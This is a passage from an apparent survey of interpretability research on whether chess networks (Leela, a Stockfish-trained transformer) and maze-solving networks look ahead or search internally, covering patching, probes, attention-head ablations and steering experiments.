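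In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move looks like a blunder unless one foresees the rook move.

Activation patching also needs an altered version of each position. For every puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They filtered these as follows:

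- The alteration had to reduce Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%.
- It could not reduce the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, since a larger fall suggested an obvious problem, such as a pawn attacking the destination square.
- It could not make the position much better for the player, because the original move might then lose probability merely to some new and easy win.

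From the remaining alterations, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. In the example, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the black king. Any piece there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works, although the position looks almost the same.

The original network takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one, and it would have been difficult to alter a whole history convincingly. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to play the same way without the history. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original, and the attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to keep their functions.

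### The square where the rook will land

The researchers patch h4 in the example by replacing its activations after a chosen layer with those from the altered position. The pieces are still in their original places, but the network now has information at h4 from a position where the mate fails.

In early layers, patching matters most at h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In middle layers, it matters most at h4, the 3rd move's target. In late layers, it matters most at g6, the 1st move's target, and the network reads the knight move's score from that square. The important information apparently moves from h6 to h4 and then to g6.

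The same sequence appeared in the average over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%.

For comparison, the researchers looked at the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves, and took the one with the largest effect in each puzzle. The average fall was only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because the most influential of 61 squares will often have some ordinary importance in the position.

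The squares of the second move, the opponent's reply, did not matter in the same way. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The replies may be too obvious to need much calculation. The test may also fail to detect their importance, because erasing the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse and so would not lower its probability.

### From h4 back to g6

If the network uses what it has computed at h4 to choose a move to g6, some component must carry that information from h4 to g6. The researchers patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest.

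In the example, the relevant weight in this head lets g6 receive information from h4. Across the dataset, the corresponding weight, from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it carries the results of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

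The network must also represent that a rook on h4 would attack along the file. To study this, Jenner and colleagues looked at heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece. They inspected random positions and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In each puzzle, they blocked the information leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, this would mean blocking information from h4 in the rook heads while leaving the connection to d4 intact, so that the network could still represent the rook move but not its consequences.

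This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so it excluded the three-move example used here to illustrate the method.

The main evidence for look-ahead is the large effect of blocking these heads at the square of a future move. Their existence alone is weak evidence. This version of Leela receives, for each square, a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so its designers supplied part of the geometry. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found that most heads in a later Leela network follow the moves of one piece, and continue to do so after that piece has left the board. The heads probably serve many purposes.

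They may also be fairly crude. In another later Leela network, the project's developers found a head that tracks which enemy pieces can move to a square, but it wrongly treated a knight on d4 as able to reach f6. They suspect the head only checks whether a suitable type of piece is at a suitable distance. Look-ahead could therefore depend on components that are themselves heuristics.

### Reading the third move

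The probe tests whether the activations specify the 3rd move, beyond holding something important at its square. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on L12H12. Given the target of the 1st move, which is g6 in the example, it assigns each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_g6) + c

where h_y and h_g6 are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c are learned in training the probe. The highest score gives the predicted target of the 3rd move, which should be h4. A second probe of the same form starts from h4 and finds the square the piece will come from, which should be d4.

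The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the 3rd move's target square peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random guess among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe evidently computes a little of the answer itself, but most of its accuracy depends on what Leela has learned.

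This and the patching and ablation results, which show that the choice of the first move depends on information at the third move's square, make a good case for look-ahead in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests with the original team's released code. They selected 23,601 puzzles by the same criteria, and their probe reached 90%. They mainly studied a different set of puzzles, in which the network finds a correct move and then drops it.

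### Look-ahead or a memorized combination

A chess player could object that the knight sacrifice is a standard pattern. After Jenner presented the results online, one commenter argued that the network might have learned to favor a knight move to g6 whenever the king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the open file. It might then have learned exceptions, such as an enemy knight guarding h4. Such a network would also need information from h4, so patching that square would have the same effect. The commenter argued that look-ahead, unlike a stock of patterns, should work even for combinations that don't resemble any in training.

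Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A rule might apply only to a rook mate on h4, to any rook mate along that file, or to any mate by any piece, and at some point it becomes a general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The attention heads are the best argument against very narrow rules, because the same few components matter across thousands of puzzles. But they don't show how the network would handle a truly new combination.

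As a test, the commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical theme removed from the mate-prediction data. A network that follows its own moves forward should still recognize mates with that theme, while one that relies on patterns should miss them. Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear, since the two tasks would share most of the network and a narrow theme might carry over from one to the other anyway.

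### How far the result reaches

The filtering that made the effects visible also limits how far the findings generalize. Jenner remarked that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. A network can also get better at puzzles while getting worse at playing full games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points in play.

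Sacrifices are heavily overrepresented in the selected puzzles. The 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The effects are generally much weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 has a smaller effect than zeroing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main result. The head may do something else in those positions, or part of what the researchers found may be specialized for sacrifices.

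The experiments also follow only one line of play, so they don't show whether Leela compares several. If it found that the sacrifice failed, it could fall back on a safe-looking move chosen by heuristics. Jenner strongly suspected that it sometimes compared lines, but had only anecdotal evidence. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and Lin, Jin and colleagues' *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) later examined longer and parallel lines.

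There is also no full account of the mechanism. The researchers located important squares and some of the connections between them, but not how the network computes that a rook on h4 gives mate.

Jenner considered the findings scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", partly because Leela seemed unlikely to have an explicit internal objective, as a mesa-optimizer would, that could be swapped for another. Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that similar methods might reveal which future actions an AI system is preparing for. Jenner answered that chess is an unusually easy case, because its rules are known exactly and stronger engines can supply the right reason for a move. Even in chess, an observer could not tell from the results whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing another goal that usually coincides with winning.

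### A network trained on Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues trained another strong chess network without a built-in search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

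Like Leela, the 270-million-parameter network learned from the results of a search. Its input is a position and one candidate move. An outside program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value, so any comparison between the immediate moves takes place outside the network. Leela's policy, by contrast, chooses a move in one forward pass. Lc0 (2024), the project that develops Leela, found that its newest network solved more of the hard puzzles in a single pass than the 270-million-parameter network did with one pass per legal move.

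Memorization can't explain the network's play, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. It could still be using heuristics or look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues suggested that this network might have learned look-ahead too. Ruoss and colleagues noted that a transformer could spread the successive steps of a search over its layers, in which case more layers should help. They compared smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. This could mean that the networks look only a few moves ahead, but deeper networks may also be harder to train.

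The network doesn't carry a plan from one turn to the next. In completely won positions, several moves can have a predicted value near 100%, and the network may start on one winning line and switch to another on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to finish such games, and added a rule that consults Stockfish when the top five moves all score above 99%.

In the main later study of its internals, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect six human strategic concepts, such as control of the center and well-placed knights. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15. The later layers might be working out the consequences of moves, or they might hold the same concepts in a form that these probes detect poorly. Lomasov and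 colleagues did not probe for future moves, so their results do not show whether this network looks ahead.

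## Leela Chess Zero: comparing lines and discarding correct answers

The patching, attention-head and probing tests by Jenner and colleagues did not establish whether Leela compares several lines, or whether it reliably plays a good move once it has found one. Later work suggests that Leela can assess two short lines in the same forward pass, but not that it searches a tree of possibilities. The later work also shows that the network often favours the right move partway through its calculation and then plays a different one.

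### Further along the line

Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the tests to the 5th and 7th moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth turns. For the 7th move, Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles with solutions exactly seven moves long and relaxed some of the original filters to find that many.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the 5th move's destination square noticeably lowered the odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the 7th move's square had only a small effect, and in the main group of puzzles a probe located that square only slightly better than it did in a network with random weights. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to extend to about the 7th move.

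Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination square. The effects were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere. They were weakest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to, as in a recapture. L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's, responded to similar patterns at moves 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. This is evidence against the network having memorized a separate rule for each distance, although a few types of puzzle didn't fit.

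However, in several types of puzzle, L12H12 sent information directly from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's square. It runs only once per forward pass, so it can't work backward through the line by carrying a result from the 5th move to the 3rd and then from the 3rd to the 1st. L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the rest. Leela seems to have several specialized routes for this information rather than a single general procedure.

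### Two promising moves

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions with two attractive lines, A and B. In these positions, Leela assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. After each first move, it assigned at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. The two first moves and two follow-ups had to go to four different squares so that patching could separate their effects. About 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

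Patching the destination of B's first move raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the destination of B's follow-up often raised the odds of A's first move too, so what Leela has computed about the third move of one line can affect whether it starts the other. Cruz concluded that the network considers several lines.

This result requires less comparison than it may seem to. The probabilities of all the moves add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If only two moves have any real chance, the log odds of A are simply

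s_A − s_B

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Suppose the scores start equal and patching B's follow-up lowers s_B by 1. The probability of A then rises from 50% to 73%, even if the network assessed the two moves entirely separately. The same would happen in a policy network that contains only heuristics.

The experiment shows that look-ahead can operate on two lines in one forward pass. L12H12 carried information within each line but little between them. If the scores measure where the two lines lead, the network would be doing a very small search, evaluating two short plans and favouring the better one. But Cruz could not tell whether the behaviour was planning or "sophisticated pattern matching". The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each type reported, and Leela clearly preferred one of the two moves in at least half of the puzzles.

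Cruz then composed some positions in which either of two first moves forces mate on the following turn, because the Lichess collection contained none of the kind needed. In one simple example, Leela chose neither mate, but L12H12 still weakly linked the squares involved in both. When Cruz altered the position to make some competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates and the links became much stronger.

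### The estimate of winning

p.b. (2024), a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, disputed the whole account in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. On this view, what looks like look-ahead is the recognition of memorized multi-move patterns.

Leela's network also has a value head, a separate output that estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. p.b. reasoned that a network that picks the first move of a forced mate because it has found the mate should also predict a win, while one that picks the move by intuition might not.

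The test used problems from the German chess composition society Schwalbe, because composers try to make the first move hard to guess and the positions are unlike those in ordinary games. From 193,704 problems, p.b. selected 1,895 with standard rules and exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. Its average estimate of the chance of winning was only about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% for those it missed. Even among solved problems, the estimate fell to around zero when White was far behind in material. If anything, Leela solved longer mates more often, although a player who calculates usually finds them harder.

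A member of Jenner and colleagues' team replied that these problems were probably too hard, and that Leela might get many first moves right because they look natural, without finding out why they work. The team had used its weaker network to filter out such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it would select puzzles transformers are bad at.

The two sides disagreed less than the post's title implies. The researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepted that the results were consistent with occasional look-ahead, but still ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's success. p.b. suggested retraining the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, because a general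 look-ahead procedure should transfer to them better than patterns would. The researcher expected some transfer but thought patterns would explain most of it, so the experiment might not settle the disagreement.

Later measurements by Sandmann and colleagues make a low estimate of winning less damaging to look-ahead than it first appears. Leela's estimate for a position is close to the average of its estimates after each possible move, weighted by how likely the policy is to play that move:

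V(s) ≈ Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m)

Here s is the position, m a move, π the policy's probability for that move and V the estimated chance of winning. A network that gives 50% to the winning move and spreads the rest over losing ones should therefore estimate a win at around 50%, even if it has correctly worked out the winning line. Leela's average estimate on the tactical puzzles it solved in this study was 63.0%. The composed problems are still evidence against general, reliable calculation, because Leela's estimates differed little between the ones it solved and the ones it missed.

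### Separate features for separate moves

Lin and colleagues took a broader approach to the question of comparison. They studied BT4, a stronger Leela transformer, and tried to break its whole calculation into simple parts. For each attention and feed-forward stage (the feed-forward stage processes each square separately), they trained a substitute made of 16,384 features, of which only 30 can be active at any one square. For a feed-forward stage with input x, the substitute computes

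z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where TopK keeps the 30 largest numbers and sets the others to zero. The output ŷ approximates what the original stage produces, and W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D are learned. Many of the resulting features have a clear meaning. For example, one is active on the player's own pawns, and another on squares that a bishop can reach.

The researchers removed each active feature's contribution in turn and measured how the probability of a given move changed. The features with the largest effects, along with their effects on each other, form what they call a reasoning pathway for that move. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. Path overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

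| Positions compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All positions | 7.05% |
| Network strongly prefers one move | 1.63% |
| Top two moves nearly tied | 8.39% |
| Top two moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means that the two moves share roughly 13 of their 100 features. Features also affected others in the same pathway much more than they affected those in the rival pathway. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and the measurements support the idea that the network evaluates candidate moves side by side.

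But Leela's design would tend to produce this separation even without any look-ahead. Each move's score depends only on its own two squares, so moves with different squares will depend on different features. Two heuristics, one favouring a queen capture and the other a pawn push, could also overlap very little.

A tree search needs branching after the first move as well. In a minimal version, the value of a first move a would be

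V(a) = min over b of [max over c of V(a, b, c)]

where b is the opponent's reply and c the player's follow-up. The player picks the best follow-up to each reply, and the opponent picks the reply that leaves the player worst off. Path overlap compares two choices of a. It does not test whether the network considers several choices of b or c after the same a, or whether it combines their values in this way.

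Cruz's two-line experiment has the same gap, because it required one dominant reply and one dominant follow-up in each line. Probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching a reply's square had no significant direct effect when the reply went to a separate square. The closest thing to a test of branching was a set of ten puzzles in which two follow-ups give mate after the same first two moves. In the clearest puzzle, both follow-ups supported the first move, but L12H12 contributed little. Ten puzzles are too few to show that Leela explores a tree.

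### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues also traced a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture. Such failures are rare, since the network solved 99.6% of a large sample of mate-in-one puzzles.

The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook can't defend that square. Features in three layers carried information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, and pushing the features strongly in the opposite direction reduced it to 0.7%. When the researchers copied a feature for the rook's defensive reach onto h7, as if the rook defended the square, the probability fell to 9.3%. The network therefore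 represented and used the main facts that make the move checkmate.

White's own pawn on g2 seems to have lowered the probability that the network gave to the mate. Removing the pawn, which plays no part in the mate, raised that probability to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's queen and king look well defended, which biases the network towards a cautious move. Their evidence for the intermediate steps in this explanation is less convincing. Directly changing a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, far less than removing the pawn did.

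A search one move deep would have found the checkmate and stopped. BT4 instead seems to have added up considerations for and against each move, and to have given an irrelevant pawn more weight than a forced win. The same method did find look-ahead in another position, where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, as in the example from Jenner and colleagues. Features for the rook's attack were active at h4 and fed into the network's representation of g6.

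### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner's team and examined which move it would play if its calculation stopped early. They used a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's normal output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. To read a move after layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later attention and feed-forward stages to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and passed the result to the usual move-scoring stage. They trained nothing new, since a decoder trained to reproduce the final answer could have hidden the disagreements they wanted to find.

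The early policies are weak but not random. In one knight-sacrifice puzzle, the preferred moves went from greedy captures in the first layers to a queen check around layer 9 and a rook move at layer 12. The winning sacrifice had a probability of 87.5% in the final output. In a tournament between the layers, numbered from 0 to 14, layer 5 was rated 993, layer 11 1117, layer 13 1670, and the full network 2268. The ranking of moves also changes greatly in the last few layers, so the earlier policies aren't just less confident versions of the final one.

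The researchers found many puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output did not, and called them forgotten puzzles. To study them in detail, they applied the filters that Jenner's team had used to select hard tactical positions, and found 8,648. They also required the full network to assign a probability of more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the preceding correct moves were on the board, so Leela could follow the winning line when given the first move.

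The researchers' main example is a mate in two that begins with a queen capture on f1.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 56.1% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 26.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 (chosen) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The value head estimated the chance of winning at 1.4% before the capture, but at 99.8% when given the position after it. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. So Leela could usually rank the two outcomes correctly when given each as a separate input. A program that made this single comparison would avoid nearly all of these mistakes, which is strong evidence that the forward pass does not reliably make the comparison internally.

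### Whether look-ahead found the lost moves

A correct move in a middle layer need not come from look-ahead. In the example above, the winning capture already ranked first at layer 0, where the network mostly favours captures of any kind, so it could have ranked first simply because it was a capture.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As before, patching the 3rd move's destination square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A probe identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, cutting the single connection in head L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections. In the queen-capture example, cutting that single connection reduced the correct move's remaining probability from 5.8%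 to 1.0%.

These results show that look-ahead supports the correct move in many forgotten puzzles, but not that the move depends on it. For a stricter test, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the head's other connections. When the researchers also cut the matching connection in a head that partly duplicates L12H12, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control.

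These percentages are lower bounds, since information about the future move can reach the first move's square by other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead produced the intermediate answer in a substantial share of cases. In many of the remaining cases, simpler preferences for checks and captures may have been enough to produce it.

### The shift towards safe play

Of the solutions Leela discarded, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and more than three quarters begin with a check. Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention stage, so the change usually happens in the final feed-forward stage.

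Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. They measured safety with handcrafted formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the conventional chess engine, which score things like the safety of the king and threats against pieces. For each layer, they calculated

Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and c is one of the Stockfish scores. This is the change in c to expect from a move drawn from that policy. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on attacking.

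To test whether this preference causes the errors, the researchers steered the network against it. They calculated a direction in the activations that increases the policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it at all 64 squares after layer 13. They chose the layer and strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles that weren't in that set. The network solved 71.7% of them. On the general set, accuracy rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. Subtracting random directions had much less effect.

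This is good causal evidence that excessive caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that caution alone explains 71.7% of them. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore answers the network had already found. Most puzzles reward aggression, so making a network more aggressive will help it solve many of them, for many possible reasons. The researchers checked whether their safety measures were just proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. Those types of moves explained part of the effect, but three of the four measures worked better than they predicted.

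*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such interventions. It looks for representations of absolute pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king, in Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter chess network. A probe could detect the pins, and changing the activations along the corresponding direction altered the network's evaluations. But two control experiments, one using a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that the pin information itself caused the change.

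### What training would have rewarded

Leela was trained to match the results of a tree search, so if that search also preferred quiet moves in these positions, the final layers would only be doing what they were trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the resulting target gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. The correct move was the search's first choice in 99.4% of the puzzles.

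In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy at layer 13 was closer to the target than the final policy, so on most of these puzzles the network fails by the standard of its own training. On solved puzzles, the final policy was closer in almost 93% of cases. The last layer makes Leela much stronger overall, but it seems to apply a rule that usually works to rare positions where it is wrong. Training probably never corrected this because these exact positions most likely never came up.

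The complete engine recovers from most of the errors because its tree search evaluates the position after the neglected move. Limited to eight positions, it found the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 positions it did so in 99.1%. When the search used suggestions from layer 13 instead of the final layer, it found the correct first move in 75.3% with only eight positions.

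### Predicting play from a known algorithm

If an observer found the winning line in Leela's look-ahead on a forgotten puzzle and predicted that Leela would play it, they would usually be right about part of the calculation but wrong about the move. The researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones using nearly the same filters, so forgotten puzzles make up more than a quarter of the combined set. That share applies only to hard tactical puzzles, not to ordinary play.

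Even after finding an algorithm inside a network and showing that it affects the output, researchers can predict what the network will do only if they also know what else affects the output and which influence is strongest in a given position. A wrong move doesn't prove that the network couldn't find the right one. In the forgotten puzzles, a fairly simple change to the activations often restored the right move.

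Sandmann and colleagues saw the same loss of correct answers in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran their causal tests on only one network. They have not worked out how the weights implement the preference for safety, and Stockfish's formulas may not match what the network represents very well. All the networks they examined also share a design that rescales activations after each stage, whereas many language models rescale them before. They therefore can't say whether the late override comes from chess, from this design or from something more general about how networks combine calculation with habit.

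## Maze solvers: path-finding procedures and a misdirected goal

A maze without loops has only one route between any two points, and a solver can find it without comparing alternatives. A network can therefore solve large mazes perfectly without searching in the strict sense, and mazes are simple enough that researchers can sometimes identify the procedure it uses instead. They have studied networks that draw a route on a picture of the maze, transformers that write out a route step by step, and an agent trained by reward to move through the maze. The networks and transformers were trained on correct routes, so we would expect them to produce routes, and the interesting question is how they find them.

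### Drawing the route

"Deep thinking" networks apply one block of layers to a problem again and again, so their users can give harder problems more computation without retraining. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks on pictures of mazes measuring 9 by 9 pixels. The walls take up pixels too, so these mazes have only a 5-by-5 grid of places where a path can turn or fork. The network computes

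φ₀ = p(x)

φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x)

answer = h(φₘ)

where x is the picture, φ the internal state, r the repeated block and m the number of iterations. The functions p and h turn the picture into an internal state and the last state into a map of the route.

One improvement was to feed the maze, x, into every iteration. Earlier networks received it only at the start, and their answers got worse if they ran for too long. The other improvement was a training routine that often starts from a partial solution, so that the network learns to make progress from any state instead of following a fixed schedule.

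Training used at most 30 iterations. When run for more iterations, the improved networks solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes on average, while every version without repeated access to the picture failed at that size. Bansal and colleagues also tested 100 mazes of 201 by 201 pixels, about 500 times the area of the training mazes. With 2,000 iterations, the network solved 74 of them and got a single pixel wrong in 20 others.

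The network also keeps using the maze to correct its answer. Bansal and colleagues ran the network for 50 iterations, by which point it had solved the maze, and then set its internal state to zero. The network solved the maze again. It also returned to the correct solution when they substituted the state from a different maze. These tests rule out a procedure that works only from a particular starting state, but they don't show which procedure the network uses.

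### Filling in dead ends

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied the mazes in ways other than size. They tested two networks with about 780,000 parameters each. One was the best of the 2022 maze networks, which they called DT-Net, and the other was PI-Net, a related network designed to iterate until its internal state stops changing.

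On the familiar kind of maze, DT-Net did even better than before, solving all 100 mazes at each size tested, up to 99 by 99, with 3,000 iterations. In training, however, the start had always been at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net, however long the networks ran. The change looks trivial to a person, and they found no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they failed. Adding loops to the mazes reduced accuracy far more, and again extra iterations didn't help.

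When DT-Net failed on mazes with loops, it tended to leave the whole loop in its answer. A textbook procedure called dead-end filling makes the same mistake. It blocks dead ends, which are open squares with only one open neighbour, other than the start and end. This creates new dead ends, which it blocks in turn until every false corridor is filled back to the junction where it began. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. A square on a loop always has at least two open neighbours, so the procedure never blocks it.

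Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including the ones where both were wrong. The shared errors matter most, since any two correct procedures will agree when they succeed.

The match is only approximate. Dead-end filling works when the start has several neighbours, whereas DT-Net often fails there. Knutson and colleagues also compared outputs and did not identify the procedure in the weights. But if DT-Net does something close to dead-end filling, it produces a complete plan without search. Dead-end filling eliminates squares by a local rule until a single route is left, without proposing routes or estimating their value.

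Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes, some of which had loops. Removing each wall with a probability of 1% was enough to raise overall accuracy sharply. But the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes than those trained without loops, and the researchers could not match the retrained networks' answers to any known procedure. They suspected that training with loops had led DT-Net to learn a rough version of a different kind of algorithm.

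Knutson and colleagues also found that DT-Net's internal state usually flips between two points indefinitely, as it did in 98 of 100 mazes measuring 59 by 59, while the answer stays correct. This complicates an earlier explanation by Bansal and colleagues, who thought these networks cope with large mazes because the internal state settles to a fixed point once the network has found the route. PI-Net always settled, yet it solved fewer of the largest mazes.

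### One route or several

More recent recurrent solvers are trained on larger mazes, and one paper's account of its network sounds much more like search. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes HRM, a network that repeatedly updates two internal states, one slow and one fast. Based on pictures of HRM's intermediate answers on mazes, the paper suggests that the network first explores several paths at once, then eliminates blocked or inefficient ones and builds up a solution.

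Those pictures are weak evidence of route comparison, because dead-end filling would also start with many open paths and gradually remove the bad ones without comparing routes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's answers on 30-by-30 mazes largely stabilize after the first of 16 rounds of updating. If HRM does compare routes, it must do most of the comparison in that first round.

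When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast state with one from another maze at the fourth round or later, the share of valid routes fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last round, when the network reads its answer from that state. The fast state therefore seems to carry the route while the network works on it. Probes of the activations detected with about 90% accuracy whether the current route was valid, but removing the directions they used did no more harm than removing random ones. They therefore found that HRM represents whether its route is valid, but not that it uses this information to accept or reject the route.

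In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) measured how far information travels in a single update. They disturbed HRM's slow state at one square of a maze and recorded where the state changed. Over 50 mazes, about 37% of the change stayed within one step along the route, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. In the Tiny Recursive Model, a related network that uses one module for both states, the figure was 58%. They concluded that the networks write information locally and that repeated updates accumulate it into a full route. This resembles how the Sokoban agent extends a path square by square, and it is more consistent with a route that grows in place than with finished routes competing.

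Another variant seems to hold one complete route at a time and revise it. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a network with two states and a single set of weights, and decoded both states after every update. One state always gave a complete candidate route, even when the route was wrong. The other left some squares undecided, and these squares changed from update to update. All five networks they trained showed this pattern, though Shen and colleagues note that they describe only how the states look when decoded. The second state was never trained to give an answer, so its undecided squares may not represent uncertainty.

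Two other designs seem to differ in whether they find the route step by step or all at once, but the evidence for both is thin. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) showed a recurrent network's attention moving along the correct path through a 39-by-39 maze. This is consistent with the network following the path step by step, but it doesn't show that the network depends on this attention. Accuracy also varied widely across three training runs, with an average of 61.6% and a standard deviation of 35.0 points.

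Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network to turn a picture of an unsolved maze gradually into a picture of the solved one. The route stayed invisible for 68% of the process and then appeared along its whole length within the next 2%. Medeiros compared this to a flash of insight and took it to rule out step-by-step construction. The training method suggests a duller explanation. The intermediate picture at time t is

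xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

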